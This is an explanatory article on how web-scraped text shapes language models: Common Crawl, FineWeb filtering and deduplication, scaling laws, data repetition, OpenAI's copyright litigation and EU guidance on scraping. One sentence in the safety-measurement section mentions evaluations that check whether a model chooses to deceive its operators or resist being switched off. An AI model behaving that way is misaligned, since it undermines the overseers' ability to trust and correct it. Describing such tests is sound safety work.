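# Whether web-scraped training data makes language models more accurate and safer

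## What is web-scraped training data, and how is its effect measured?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on one. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, called a corpus, and much of that text, often most of it, comes from the public web. Web-scraped data is text that software has copied automatically from public web pages. Developers collect it with their own crawler or get it from an archive that someone else keeps. They usually measure a corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and large corpora now contain ten or twenty trillion tokens.

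Developers say that web-scraped text makes their models more capable, more accurate and safer to use. These are causal claims, and a web page goes through many steps between its publication and the answer that a user reads. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a copyright case brought by a group of authors, gives the basic reason for using the web, which is that a useful model needs "hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words" from many different sources, and the internet has them.

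### From web page to corpus

A crawler downloads a page, collects its links and then downloads the pages they lead to. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. Crawling at scale is expensive, so many developers start from Common Crawl instead.

Common Crawl is a small American nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2008 and gives the results away. It says its archive holds more than ten petabytes, and it adds a new crawl about once a month. The August 2026 crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (a host is roughly a website), according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026). In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) checked 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had been trained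 on some filtered version of the archive. The true number could be higher, because the developers of several well-known models, including GPT-4, had disclosed nothing about their data. OpenAI has since acknowledged in its brief that its models after GPT-3.5 used Common Crawl material.

The archive is an incomplete and unrepresentative sample of the web. Its crawler favours sites close to the centre of the web's network of links, which, Baack argues, makes pages from digitally marginal communities less likely to be included. English dominates the archive. The crawler also obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should not access, and Facebook and the *New York Times* both block it from most or all of their pages. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) reports that 4.78% of Slovak sites missing from the Common Crawl list opt out of AI training, compared with 2.94%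 of those on it. Common Crawl notes that even prominent sites that allow the crawler tend to be underrepresented, because it limits the load it puts on any one server.

Common Crawl's text is unvetted. The archive deliberately keeps hate speech, for instance, so that researchers can study it. Common Crawl says that it does not go behind paywalls, but PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that a 2025 investigation by Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* found millions of normally paywalled articles in the archive. The archive also contains more AI-generated text than it used to. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors over 5.1 million archived pages and corrected for the detectors' known error rates. They estimated that about 24% of usable pages in August 2026 contained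 text that a language model had written or edited, up from close to zero in 2021. A result about web text from 2019 may therefore not apply to web text from 2026.

Every developer processes the archive before training on it. The raw pages are HTML, full of menus, cookie notices and code, so a program has to extract the readable text. Common Crawl offers a plain-text version, but Penedo and colleagues found too much menu text in it, so they extracted the text again from the original files to build FineWeb, a public corpus. They then used a small classifier to estimate how likely each page was to be in English, and removed pages that scored below 0.65. They removed more with blocklists of adult sites and simple rules against repetitive or garbled text. About 36 trillion tokens remained from 96 crawls.

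Much of that is the same text over and over. The developers of a small Chinese-English model write in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) that a single drop-down menu of month names turned up 156,000 times in Common Crawl. An exact search catches a string like that, but near-copies (the same press release with a different header, say) need a fuzzier method. Penedo and colleagues used one called MinHash. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree in at least one group. If s is the overlap between two documents (the runs they share, as a fraction of all the distinct runs in either), the chance of a match is

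1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which comes to about 5% for documents that overlap by half, 77% at three quarters and almost 100% at nine tenths. One document from every cluster of duplicates stays. When the group did this within each crawl separately, 20 trillion tokens survived, and further quality rules brought the finished corpus to 15 trillion.

In this field, a page's "quality" means a classifier's estimate of how useful the page will be for training. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) warns that this estimate is only a proxy for how well the resulting model does on tests. Across 5.7 million hosts, Ostendorff found almost no correlation (−0.08) between the share of a host's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched and the share of those fetched pages that passed a strict quality filter. He estimates that each crawl he examined missed tens of millions of high-quality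 pages.

In the last step, mixing, developers decide how much of the corpus each kind of source will supply. For its *Olmo 3* (2025) model, the Allen Institute for AI started with 8.14 trillion tokens of Common Crawl pages and used 4.51 trillion, which made up 76.1% of the mix. Academic PDFs made up 13.6% and code from GitHub 6.9%. Web data is roughly 80% of the 450 billion training tokens for *OPEN-1B* (2026) and the largest component of the 12.5 trillion for *Motif 3* (2026). *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) puts all of Common Crawl before 2023 at 240 trillion tokens before any filtering.

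These shares are hard to compare because "web" is not defined consistently. GitHub is a public website, yet its code usually counts as a separate source. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which trained its *K2-Horizon* (2026) models on up to 22 trillion tokens, counts Wikipedia, court opinions and patents as "web". Its web category also includes Nemotron-CC, a public corpus from the chipmaker Nvidia. About three quarters of the Nemotron-CC tokens that the team kept are synthetic, meaning that a language model rephrased web text, translated it or turned it into questions and answers. Whether the result is still web-scraped data is partly a matter of judgment. The team's figure of "36.8% web" for one of its candidate mixes is therefore not directly comparable with "76.1% web".

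### Pretraining, post-training and retrieval

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model takes an excerpt from the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next. In an example from OpenAI, the excerpt is "drink red wine with", and the model gives "chicken" a probability of 35% and "beef" 20%. The error is called the loss, and for a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is about 1.05 (−ln 0.35) if the next word in the original text is "chicken" and about 1.61 (−ln 0.20) if it is "beef". The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make the correct token slightly more probable, and repeats this process millions of times. The model learns grammar, facts, styles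 of argument and common errors this way, to the extent that they help it predict text.

The result is a base model, which continues text. It does not reliably follow instructions, and it will reproduce unpleasant content from its corpus. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People write example answers or rate the model's attempts, or software checks whether a task was done correctly, and further training pushes the model towards what scored well. OpenAI says its models learn to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones at this stage.

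How much post-training changes a model's scores depends on the test. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team ran the same tests on Qwen3.5 9B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, before and after its post-training. The score rose from 87.4 to 88.1 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and from 80.4 to 89.9 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. On a set of short programming problems, it fell from 89.2 to 80.2. The model's knowledge seems to come almost entirely from pretraining, while its ability to follow instructions depends a good deal on post-training. A company that attributes its assistant's good manners to web data may therefore be crediting the wrong stage of training.

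Testing the base model doesn't always isolate the effect of web data, because pretraining has begun to include the kind of data used in post-training. The K2 Team formatted 32 million assistant-style conversations as plain text and added them to pretraining, and the pool they came from includes conversations about safety. A base model trained on that corpus may well decline a harmful request without any post-training, and that refusal would be weak evidence that web data made the model safer.

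Many products now look up web documents while they answer, so a correct answer may come from retrieval rather than training. For example, a chatbot that correctly gives yesterday's election result has just retrieved a page about it. To measure what web text contributed in training, a researcher has to switch retrieval off.

### Measuring capability, accuracy and safety

Capability means how well a model performs tasks in general. The cheapest measure is validation loss, the average loss on text that developers held back from training:

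loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before it)

where N is the number of held-back tokens. Lower is better. Since models divide text into tokens differently, the K2 Team converts its losses to bits per byte of text, which makes them comparable. The choice of held-back text matters as well, because a model that trained mostly on web pages has an advantage in predicting web pages. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, are closer to what users care about, but they suffer from contamination: the questions are often on the web, and a model that met them in training may score well from memory. The K2 Team removed more than 88,000 documents from its training data because they overlapped with tests that it meant to use.

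Factual accuracy is a narrower measure. The standard test is closed-book, meaning that the model answers factual questions without retrieval, and the simplest score is the share it gets right. That score doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from "I don't know", so researchers also report a hallucination rate, which measures how often the model makes plausible but false statements. Definitions of the rate vary. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 30 wrong and declines to answer 10, its hallucination rate is 30% as a share of all questions, but 75% as a share of those it failed to answer correctly. A second model that gets 50 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 has fewer correct answers but lower hallucination rates (10% and 20%). Which model is "more accurate" depends on the score, and post-training largely determines how readily a model declines to answer.

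Safety has no single measure. To test for toxic output, researchers give a model the opening of a sentence and have a classifier judge whether the continuation is abusive. To test for dangerous knowledge, they ask exam questions on subjects such as pathogens or hacking and count a high score as bad. Both tests work on a base model. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out (often under prompts designed to trick it), makes most sense for a finished assistant. A model that refused everything would score a perfect zero, so careful evaluations also count refusals of harmless requests. Researchers also test for misaligned answers by giving the model a choice in some scenario and checking whether it chooses, for example, to deceive its operators or resist being switched off. A corpus could easily make a model better on one of these measures and worse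 on another. For example, web pages about chemistry raise dangerous knowledge, but they may also help a model tell a harmless chemistry question from a harmful one.

### Ablations and baselines

In an ablation, researchers train otherwise identical models with and without one ingredient and compare them to measure its effect. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 such models to build the FineWeb dataset. All the models had 1.71 billion parameters and the same design, and within each experiment they were trained on the same number of tokens, so only the data differed. The researchers trained two models on each version of the data, with different random samples and starting points, and averaged their scores to reduce the effect of chance.

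Suppose one model trains on 100 billion tokens, 70 billion of them from web pages and the rest from books and code, and an otherwise identical model trains without the web pages. If the second model trains only on the remaining 30 billion tokens, it will probably do worse, but that may only show that more text is better than less. If its developer repeats the books and code more than three times to make up the difference, the comparison is between fresh text and repeated text. Replacing the web pages with licensed newspapers, or with text that another model wrote, tests something different again. The web-trained model's scores are the same in every case, but the baseline changes, so "web data helps" could be true against one baseline and false against another.

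In *K2-Horizon*, the better training mix appeared to depend on model size. Before its main training runs, the K2 Team compared three candidate mixes. One drew 36.8% of its tokens from web text, while another drew 23.0% from the web and included more mathematics and more instructions with worked answers. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the mix with less web text averaged 40.5 across 13 benchmarks, against 36.6 for the web-heavy mix. The team then fitted curves to many small runs to project scores for a model with about 31 billion parameters. The projection favored the web-heavy mix, 57.4 to 55.1, and the team based its choice on it.

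This is some evidence, though not strong, that web text helps larger models more. The projection is for a model about 20 times the size of the largest one in the fit and 340 times the largest amount of training text, and the team did not check it by training the losing mix at full size. The mixes also differ in several ingredients, so the gap between them is not the effect of web text alone. Neither ranking shows how a model would do with no web text, because all three mixes were at least 23% web text.

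## What do developers claim for web-scraped data, and what do those claims imply?

OpenAI told the House of Lords in written evidence in December 2023 that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials" (quoted in Willison, 2024). It reasoned that copyright now covers almost everything people produce, including blog posts, forum posts and scraps of code. It added that training only on public-domain books and drawings from more than a century ago might be "an interesting experiment" but would not produce systems that meet people's needs.

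Taken literally, OpenAI's claim is about copyright rather than scraping. Wikipedia and most open-source code are under copyright, but their authors have given everyone permission to reuse them. A developer that trained only on openly licensed text would still be using copyrighted materials, so OpenAI's claim would remain true even if that developer fully succeeded, though it would matter much less. The alternative that OpenAI dismissed, training on century-old books, is also about the weakest one available. It leaves out modern text under open licences, text that a developer pays for, and recent documents that have no copyright, such as the writings of US federal employees.

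The word "leading" is also ambiguous. If it means the best models of 2023, a developer with a restricted corpus could disprove the claim simply because training methods have improved since then. If it means the best models at any given time, a developer that uses less text will probably always be somewhat behind rivals that use everything, so it is hard to see what could disprove the claim.

### The developers' case

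OpenAI argued in *Our approach to data and AI* (May 2024) that more diverse datasets give a model more diverse knowledge and languages, and let AI "safely serve" more people and countries. The company didn't define "safely" or describe any test. The word most naturally refers to coverage, since a model that has seen little Icelandic may misunderstand an Icelandic speaker's question about medication. That is plausible, but it differs from claiming that web text makes a model less abusive or less willing to help with a weapon. OpenAI's example of a small language also involves a partnership with the government of Iceland, not scraping. The company credits two other partners, Khan Academy and ExamSolutions, with helping to improve its model's mathematics.

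In the same post, OpenAI says it trains on publicly available data, mostly from standard datasets and web crawls, on non-public archives from partners, and on feedback from trainers, staff, red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) and users whose settings allow it. Users' chats belong with the feedback. If a company says that data from its users makes its models safer, it means conversations and ratings, not scraped pages. OpenAI blurs this distinction a little when it says that it relies primarily on publicly available information "to teach our models how to be helpful". In its 2026 court briefs, it credits post-training with making the models helpful.

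OpenAI also does not claim to need the whole web. It says in the post that it leaves out sources it knows have paywalls, and sources that mainly collect personal information, break its policies or have opted out.

OpenAI's September 2026 briefs give the fullest account of why it wanted broad text. OpenAI told the court that it set out to build "generalist" models that could "seamlessly mix together or switch between many tasks and skills", so it collected text from many kinds of site without targeting news or any other category. In its brief against the authors, OpenAI says that it trained GPT-1 and GPT-2 on self-published books and other internet text, and that "it soon became clear" that further progress required a larger and more diverse corpus. It says it therefore used broader mixtures for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which included books from Library Genesis, an online library of pirated copies.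 This history is weak evidence about the effect of the data, because GPT-3 was also far larger than GPT-2.

OpenAI also says its models can describe how the Giants won the pennant in 1951 because they trained on such a broad array of material. It says a model learns that John Adams was the second president by training on thousands of texts about the period. If so, web text should help most with facts that many pages repeat, and much less with a fact that appears on only three. OpenAI says that ChatGPT at its launch had no information about anything after its training data ended, and that it added web browsing in early 2023 for this reason.

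The briefs do not claim that web text makes models safer. OpenAI attributes safe behaviour to post-training and pre-release testing, and says that it trains its models rigorously to "minimize potential bias from its training data". This implies that the training data is a source of potential bias that post-training has to reduce, which is in tension with the 2024 post's suggestion that more diverse data makes AI safer to use.

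Microsoft, OpenAI's co-defendant, also told the court that training the model behind its Copilot assistant on books and news articles is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. For Meta and Anthropic, the closest equivalents are two 2025 rulings that OpenAI quotes. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge found it "reasonably necessary" for Meta to use whole books to train its models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge reasoned that because using so many works was reasonably necessary, using any one of them was about as reasonable as using any other. Both findings concern how much a developer may copy for a given purpose, and neither quoted passage compares a model trained on the books with one trained without them.

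### The authors' and publishers' answer

OpenAI wrote its briefs for *In re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, which is before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, traces the litigation to suits that the Authors Guild and the *New York Times* brought in late 2023. A dozen similar cases were brought together in Stein's court in April 2025. Both sides have asked him to decide without a trial whether the training was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. On 6 November 2026 Stein allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs, and he had not yet ruled on fair use when Hendrix wrote on 11 November.

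The authors want the judge to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed their copyrights in three ways. The Authors Guild says the companies pirated the books, copied them to train AI and traded them with each other "as currency". In their motion, quoted in MLex's *OpenAI built models on 'mass piracy' posing 'existential threat'* (2026), the authors call the ChatGPT models "an existential threat to those who write and publish books". According to Hendrix, the news publishers say the training is unlicensed copying that produces competitors to their own work.

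OpenAI says it is undisputed that the models in the case required enormous volumes of text. The relevant dispute is over whose text they required and whether OpenAI could have paid for it. The writers suing OpenAI allege that it harmed them by not paying to acquire or use their books. Some text is for sale, since OpenAI's 2024 post announced partnerships with the *Financial Times*, *Le Monde*, Prisa and Axel Springer and said that it might train on their content. But OpenAI also said that it doesn't pursue paid partnerships for purely public material. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), Sag, a law professor, supports OpenAI on this point. He argues that licensing content at internet scale is impossible, and that deals made for access or to avoid a lawsuit do not prove that a wider market exists.

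Sag has a point about volume, because licensed newspapers could not supply as many tokens as the web. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. If an average article runs to 1,000 tokens (a guess, but probably the right order of magnitude), those works total about 11 billion tokens, or less than 0.1% of the 15 trillion in FineWeb.

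The rights holders' better argument is that edited, carefully written text is worth more per token than the average web page. Sag rejects the idea that models "absorb" the expressive value of the works they train on, calling such claims "vague assertions." The dispute is partly legal, about what copyright protects, and partly empirical. An ablation could settle the empirical part by comparing training on the newspapers with training on the same number of tokens of ordinary web text. Negotiation and cost may make it impossible to license the whole web, but that doesn't show that a model needs the whole web.

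OpenAI calls the authors' 212 books an "infinitesimal portion" of its training corpus, but also argues that it needed works like them. Both claims can be true, since leaving out 212 books might change nothing measurable while leaving out all books changes a good deal. But the first claim is about one source and the second is about the whole corpus, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. OpenAI also says that none of the models at issue after GPT-3.5 trained on material from Library Genesis. Those models were better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that this collection wasn't essential. This is weak evidence, because much else changed between the models, and OpenAI accepts that at least some of the books, or parts of them, also appear on websites it did use.

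OpenAI has asserted that models trained only on public-domain text would be inadequate. Experiments with public-domain and openly licensed corpora can test that claim.

### Five claims that need separate tests

Most of these statements run several claims together. It helps to pull them apart, because the same experiment can support one and undermine another.

| Claim | What would count against it |
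|---|---|
| Web text is necessary | A model trained without it does as well as comparable models trained with it |
| More web text helps | Scores stop rising as a developer adds fresh web text, or rise just as much with other text |
| Diversity helps | A corpus from fewer kinds of source does as well with the same number of tokens |
| A given source helps | Scores stay the same when more of the remaining text takes the source's place |
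| Web text makes models safer | After identical post-training, the model with more web text does no better on safety tests, or does worse |

The claim that web-scraped data is necessary is the strongest one developers make and the easiest to refute, because one good counterexample is enough. Failed attempts to do without such data can't prove the claim, because even if five developers build poor models from openly licensed text, a sixth may succeed with a better corpus or more money. The claim also means little unless it specifies what the data is necessary for. A model that summarises court opinions has very different requirements from a "generalist" that must discuss baseball and hurricanes.

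The claims about quantity, diversity and individual sources are easy to confuse, and some notation makes the difference clearer. Let S(N, M) be the score of a model trained on N tokens drawn from a mixture M, with everything else fixed. "More helps" means that S rises with N while M stays the same. "Diversity helps" means that

S(N, broad mixture) > S(N, narrow mixture)

for the same N. The value of a single source is

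S(N, M) − S(N, M without that source)

again with N the same on both sides. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI changed N, M and the model itself, so the improvement can't be assigned to any one of them. S can stand for general capability or for accuracy on closed-book questions, and a result for one does not automatically carry over to the other. A large archive of forum posts could conceivably improve a model's conversation and do nothing for its facts.

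A test of the safety claim must compare models with identical post-training, because OpenAI attributes most of its models' safety to that stage. If "safely serve" refers to language coverage, the test should add text in a neglected language and check whether harmful mistakes in that language become rarer. A toxicity score in English would not measure that.

For all five claims, the developers' documents contain far more assertion than measurement. The passage from the Lords evidence and the 2024 post contain no data. The court briefs contain plenty of numbers, but they mostly measure other things, such as copying in the output. For instance, OpenAI's expert found verbatim or near-verbatim text from the authors' books 14 times in a sample from 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and verbatim text from the publishers' articles 24 times. When OpenAI says that a useful model requires such a large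 and varied corpus, it cites its own statement of undisputed facts. The United States (2026), in a filing that supports OpenAI, cites scientific breakthroughs made with language models to argue that the models are valuable, but this doesn't show which text made them valuable.

OpenAI says its core measure of pretraining is test loss, also called validation loss. Comparing test loss across different corpora would provide direct evidence of the data's effect, but in its brief OpenAI uses the measure to argue that its models learn general patterns and do not simply store their training text.

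### Why necessity matters in European law

In the United States, a finding that copying was "reasonably necessary" strengthens a fair-use defence, while in the European Union, necessity can decide whether a developer may scrape personal data at all. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, covers any information about an identifiable living person, so it applies to many ordinary web pages. It allows a company to process such information only on one of six legal grounds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance on this in July 2026.

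The board thinks consent will rarely work as a legal ground because a developer has no contact with the millions of people whose posts it collects. PPC Land reports that the board also does not accept the mere absence of a robots.txt file as consent. That leaves "legitimate interest", which private companies often use as their ground for scraping. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the developer must have a legitimate interest, show "the necessity to process personal data" in pursuing it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it.

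The board set out the general test for necessity in *Guidelines 1/2024*, its wider guidance on legitimate interest, which it finalised on 10 November 2026. Processing personal data is necessary only if the interest "cannot reasonably be achieved just as effectively by other means" that restrict people's rights and freedoms less. If such means exist, the company cannot rely on legitimate interest.

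"Just as effectively" requires a comparison with the model trained on scraped data, but the test sets no numerical margin, and "reasonably" is open to interpretation. If a developer replaced scraped personal data with synthetic text and its model scored two points lower on average, people could argue either way about whether the synthetic text was just as effective. The result also depends heavily on how the developer describes its interest. According to PPC Land, the board accepts a conversational assistant or a fraud detector as legitimate aims, and lets developers of general-purpose models refer to a broader objective. A company that wants a "generalist" can therefore argue that it needs nearly everything, including twenty years of forum posts that a fraud detector probably wouldn't need.

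The developer must justify using personal data, which is only part of web text. Proving that a model needs billions of web pages would not show that it needs the names, addresses and health complaints in them. An experiment that fits the legal test would compare a model trained on the original pages with one trained on the same pages after software had removed or disguised the personal details. Removing all of those details would make the model less accurate on some subjects. For example, a model that had never seen the name of a living politician would be poor at answering questions about politics.

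The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) recommends that developers consider synthetic data before they collect any data and, where feasible, replace some or all of the real data with it afterwards. Its earlier opinion on AI models (EDPB, 2024) accepted that developers may need personal data to avoid bias and errors if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do so effectively. But where synthetic data is rewritten web text, as in much of Nemotron-CC, it depends on the same scraping and may carry over the same personal details.

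The board's guidance also counts against OpenAI's case for breadth. According to PPC Land, the board says that developers may need to avoid scraping "a wide part of the internet" to meet the necessity condition, though it does not forbid training on large volumes of data. It advises developers to avoid sites that signal their opposition through robots.txt or similar means. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the board repeated this advice in a four-page summary in October. A developer's best reply would be good evidence that diversity helps at a fixed number of tokens. Evidence that more text helps would be weaker, because the regulator could suggest collecting more from fewer, less sensitive sites.

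The regulators are wary of the accuracy of scraped text. The European Data Protection Board recommends reliable sources, timestamps and checks on the data before training. The law firm Sidley Austin explains the concern in *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), saying that scraped pages may be out of date or come from sites with no editorial standards, and that inaccurate training data makes false or harmful output more likely. Neither Sidley nor OpenAI supports its view of accuracy with a controlled comparison.

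The scraping guidelines are not final. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and in mid-November the EDPB still listed only version 1.0. EPIC, an American privacy group, believes scraping for AI training is nearly always illegal and has urged the board to state more firmly when it is. It also objects that the draft leaves out companies that scrape data without initially intending to train AI on it. By contrast, Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the EU's member states agreed on 21 October to a negotiating position that would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

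## How much capability comes from the amount and selection of web text?

A language model predicts text better as its training corpus grows, but the gains shrink at a fairly regular rate. Researchers describe this pattern with a scaling law, an equation fitted to the losses of many training runs. Scaling laws are the best evidence that more text helps, though they don't separate web text from other text. Experiments since 2023 have found that the choice of pages also matters a great deal.

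### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with the equation

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trained on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

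A model with 70 billion parameters has a size term of 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.08. If it trains on 100 billion tokens, its data term is 410.7/(10¹¹)^0.28, or about 0.34, and its total loss is 2.12. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the correct next token is about 12%. With a hundred times as much text, the loss falls to 1.87 and the probability rises to about 15%.

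These coefficients were somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the equation. They got E = 1.82, A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The DeepMind team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The team had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

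| Training tokens | Data term, 2022 fit | Loss of a 70B model, 2022 fit | Data term, 2024 refit | Loss of a 70B model, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.34 | 2.12 | 0.20 | 2.10 |
| 1 trillion | 0.18 | 1.95 | 0.085 | 1.98 |
| 10 trillion | 0.09 | 1.87 | 0.037 | 1.94 |

The two fits nearly match at 100 billion tokens, which is within the range of the experiments. They differ more at the amounts of text that developers use now. Going from one trillion tokens to ten trillion lowers the loss by 0.085 in the original fit and by only 0.048 in the refit. Both numbers are extrapolations, since ten trillion tokens is 20 times the largest amount in the experiments. The form of the equation is also uncertain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different equation, whose error in extrapolating to more text was less than half that of the DeepMind formula on one collection of training runs (0.88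 against 1.98).

The law also implies how a developer should divide a fixed budget. The computation needed for training is roughly C = 6ND, so a larger model leaves less for text. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimising the loss gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays at about 20 to 1 and hardly changes with the budget. The DeepMind team tested this ratio with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about the same amount of computation but had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The extra text more than made up for Chinchilla's smaller size, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher.

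This is good evidence for more text, but not for web text in particular. Web pages supplied a little over half of Chinchilla's corpus, and books supplied 30%. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on C4, a public corpus of filtered web pages, and on code from GitHub, and found about the same best balance between model size and amount of text each time. So the benefit of quantity doesn't seem to depend much on the source. A developer with ten trillion tokens from another source might do as well, but for most developers the web is the only place to find that much text.

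### Repeating text, and how much is left

The law assumes that every token is new. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, asked what happens when a developer runs out and uses the same text again. They trained about 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, on subsets of C4. To fit the results, they replaced D in the law with an effective amount of text:

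D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes over the same text (R = 3) are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, so the repeated text is almost as good as fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

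An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. A developer that loses three quarters of its text can therefore recover most of the value by repeating the rest, at least at this scale, but one that loses 99% can't. The formula also underestimates the loss when text is repeated many times, because in some runs with 44 passes the loss began to rise partway through training.

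Most languages already have a limited supply of web text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one public web corpus leaves on the order of 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. Even with unlimited repetition, training on that text is equivalent to training on at most 1.6 billion unique tokens. More web text would probably help most in these languages, if it exists.

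The standard estimate of the total amount of web text comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024). The paper estimates that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of text, or roughly 1,750 tokens, per page. After allowing for uncertainty, it estimates that the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Its estimates are 130 trillion for Common Crawl alone and 3,100 trillion for the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach.

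Much web text is useless for training. The research organisation Epoch AI judged that developers can use only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance, and that repeating the remaining text in training multiplies its value by three to five. Its summary, *Will we run out of data?*, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

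Villalobos and colleagues also found that the largest training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year, reaching roughly 10 trillion tokens by 2024. They projected that developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. At that growth rate, the largest corpus of 2026 would contain nearly 60 trillion tokens. Openly documented corpora are much smaller (K2-Horizon used up to 22 trillion), though the leading companies rarely publish their totals.

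The remaining text may also improve models less than its volume suggests. Going from 15 trillion tokens to all 300 trillion would lower the loss by about 0.05 under the 2022 coefficients and about 0.02 under the refit. Going from 100 billion to one trillion lowers it by 0.16 and 0.11, respectively. The estimates for 300 trillion tokens are very long extrapolations, but they suggest that a developer with 15 trillion has already had most of the benefit of quantity.

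### From curated sources to filtered web pages

Until about 2023, most developers considered web pages low-quality text that was useful for bulk but needed to be combined with books, papers and other hand-picked sources. Web pages made up 60% of the training corpus for GPT-3, 27% of the one for Google's PaLM, and 18% of The Pile, then the most popular public training corpus.

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, challenged this view. They built a corpus of five trillion tokens from Common Crawl alone, deliberately leaving out Wikipedia, arXiv and other well-regarded sites. Their pipeline removed nearly 90% of the documents. They trained identical models on RefinedWeb and on other corpora and averaged the scores on six tests, mostly of common sense and simple science. With one billion parameters and 27 billion tokens, the model trained on RefinedWeb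 scored 56.2% and the one trained on The Pile scored 53.4%. With three billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, the scores were 59.8% and 57.9%.

The smaller model scored 52.7% when trained on the same web text before quality filtering and deduplication, slightly worse than when trained on The Pile. When the team applied its filters and deduplication to The Pile, the score for that corpus rose to 55.2%. So about two thirds of RefinedWeb's lead came from cleaning, and only one percentage point remained when both corpora were clean. The tests don't measure programming, though The Pile includes code. The experiment shows that clean web text can match a curated corpus on these tests, and this result changed practice. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a training mix of 3.5 trillion tokens, with 84% from the web and 16% from curated sources.

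Models trained on FineWeb, which Guilherme Penedo also led, scored higher than models trained on RefinedWeb, C4 or The Pile when each had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on 350 billion tokens. One of the FineWeb experiments also showed that deduplication can discard better text than it keeps. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls at once, which left four trillion tokens and barely improved the model. For a crawl from 2013, a model trained on the 10% of text that remained did worse than one trained on the 90% that had been removed. The remaining text was full of advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages probably tend to reappear from crawl to crawl, so deduplicating all the crawls together removes them from the older ones and leaves the junk that appeared only once. Deduplicating each crawl separately avoided the problem.

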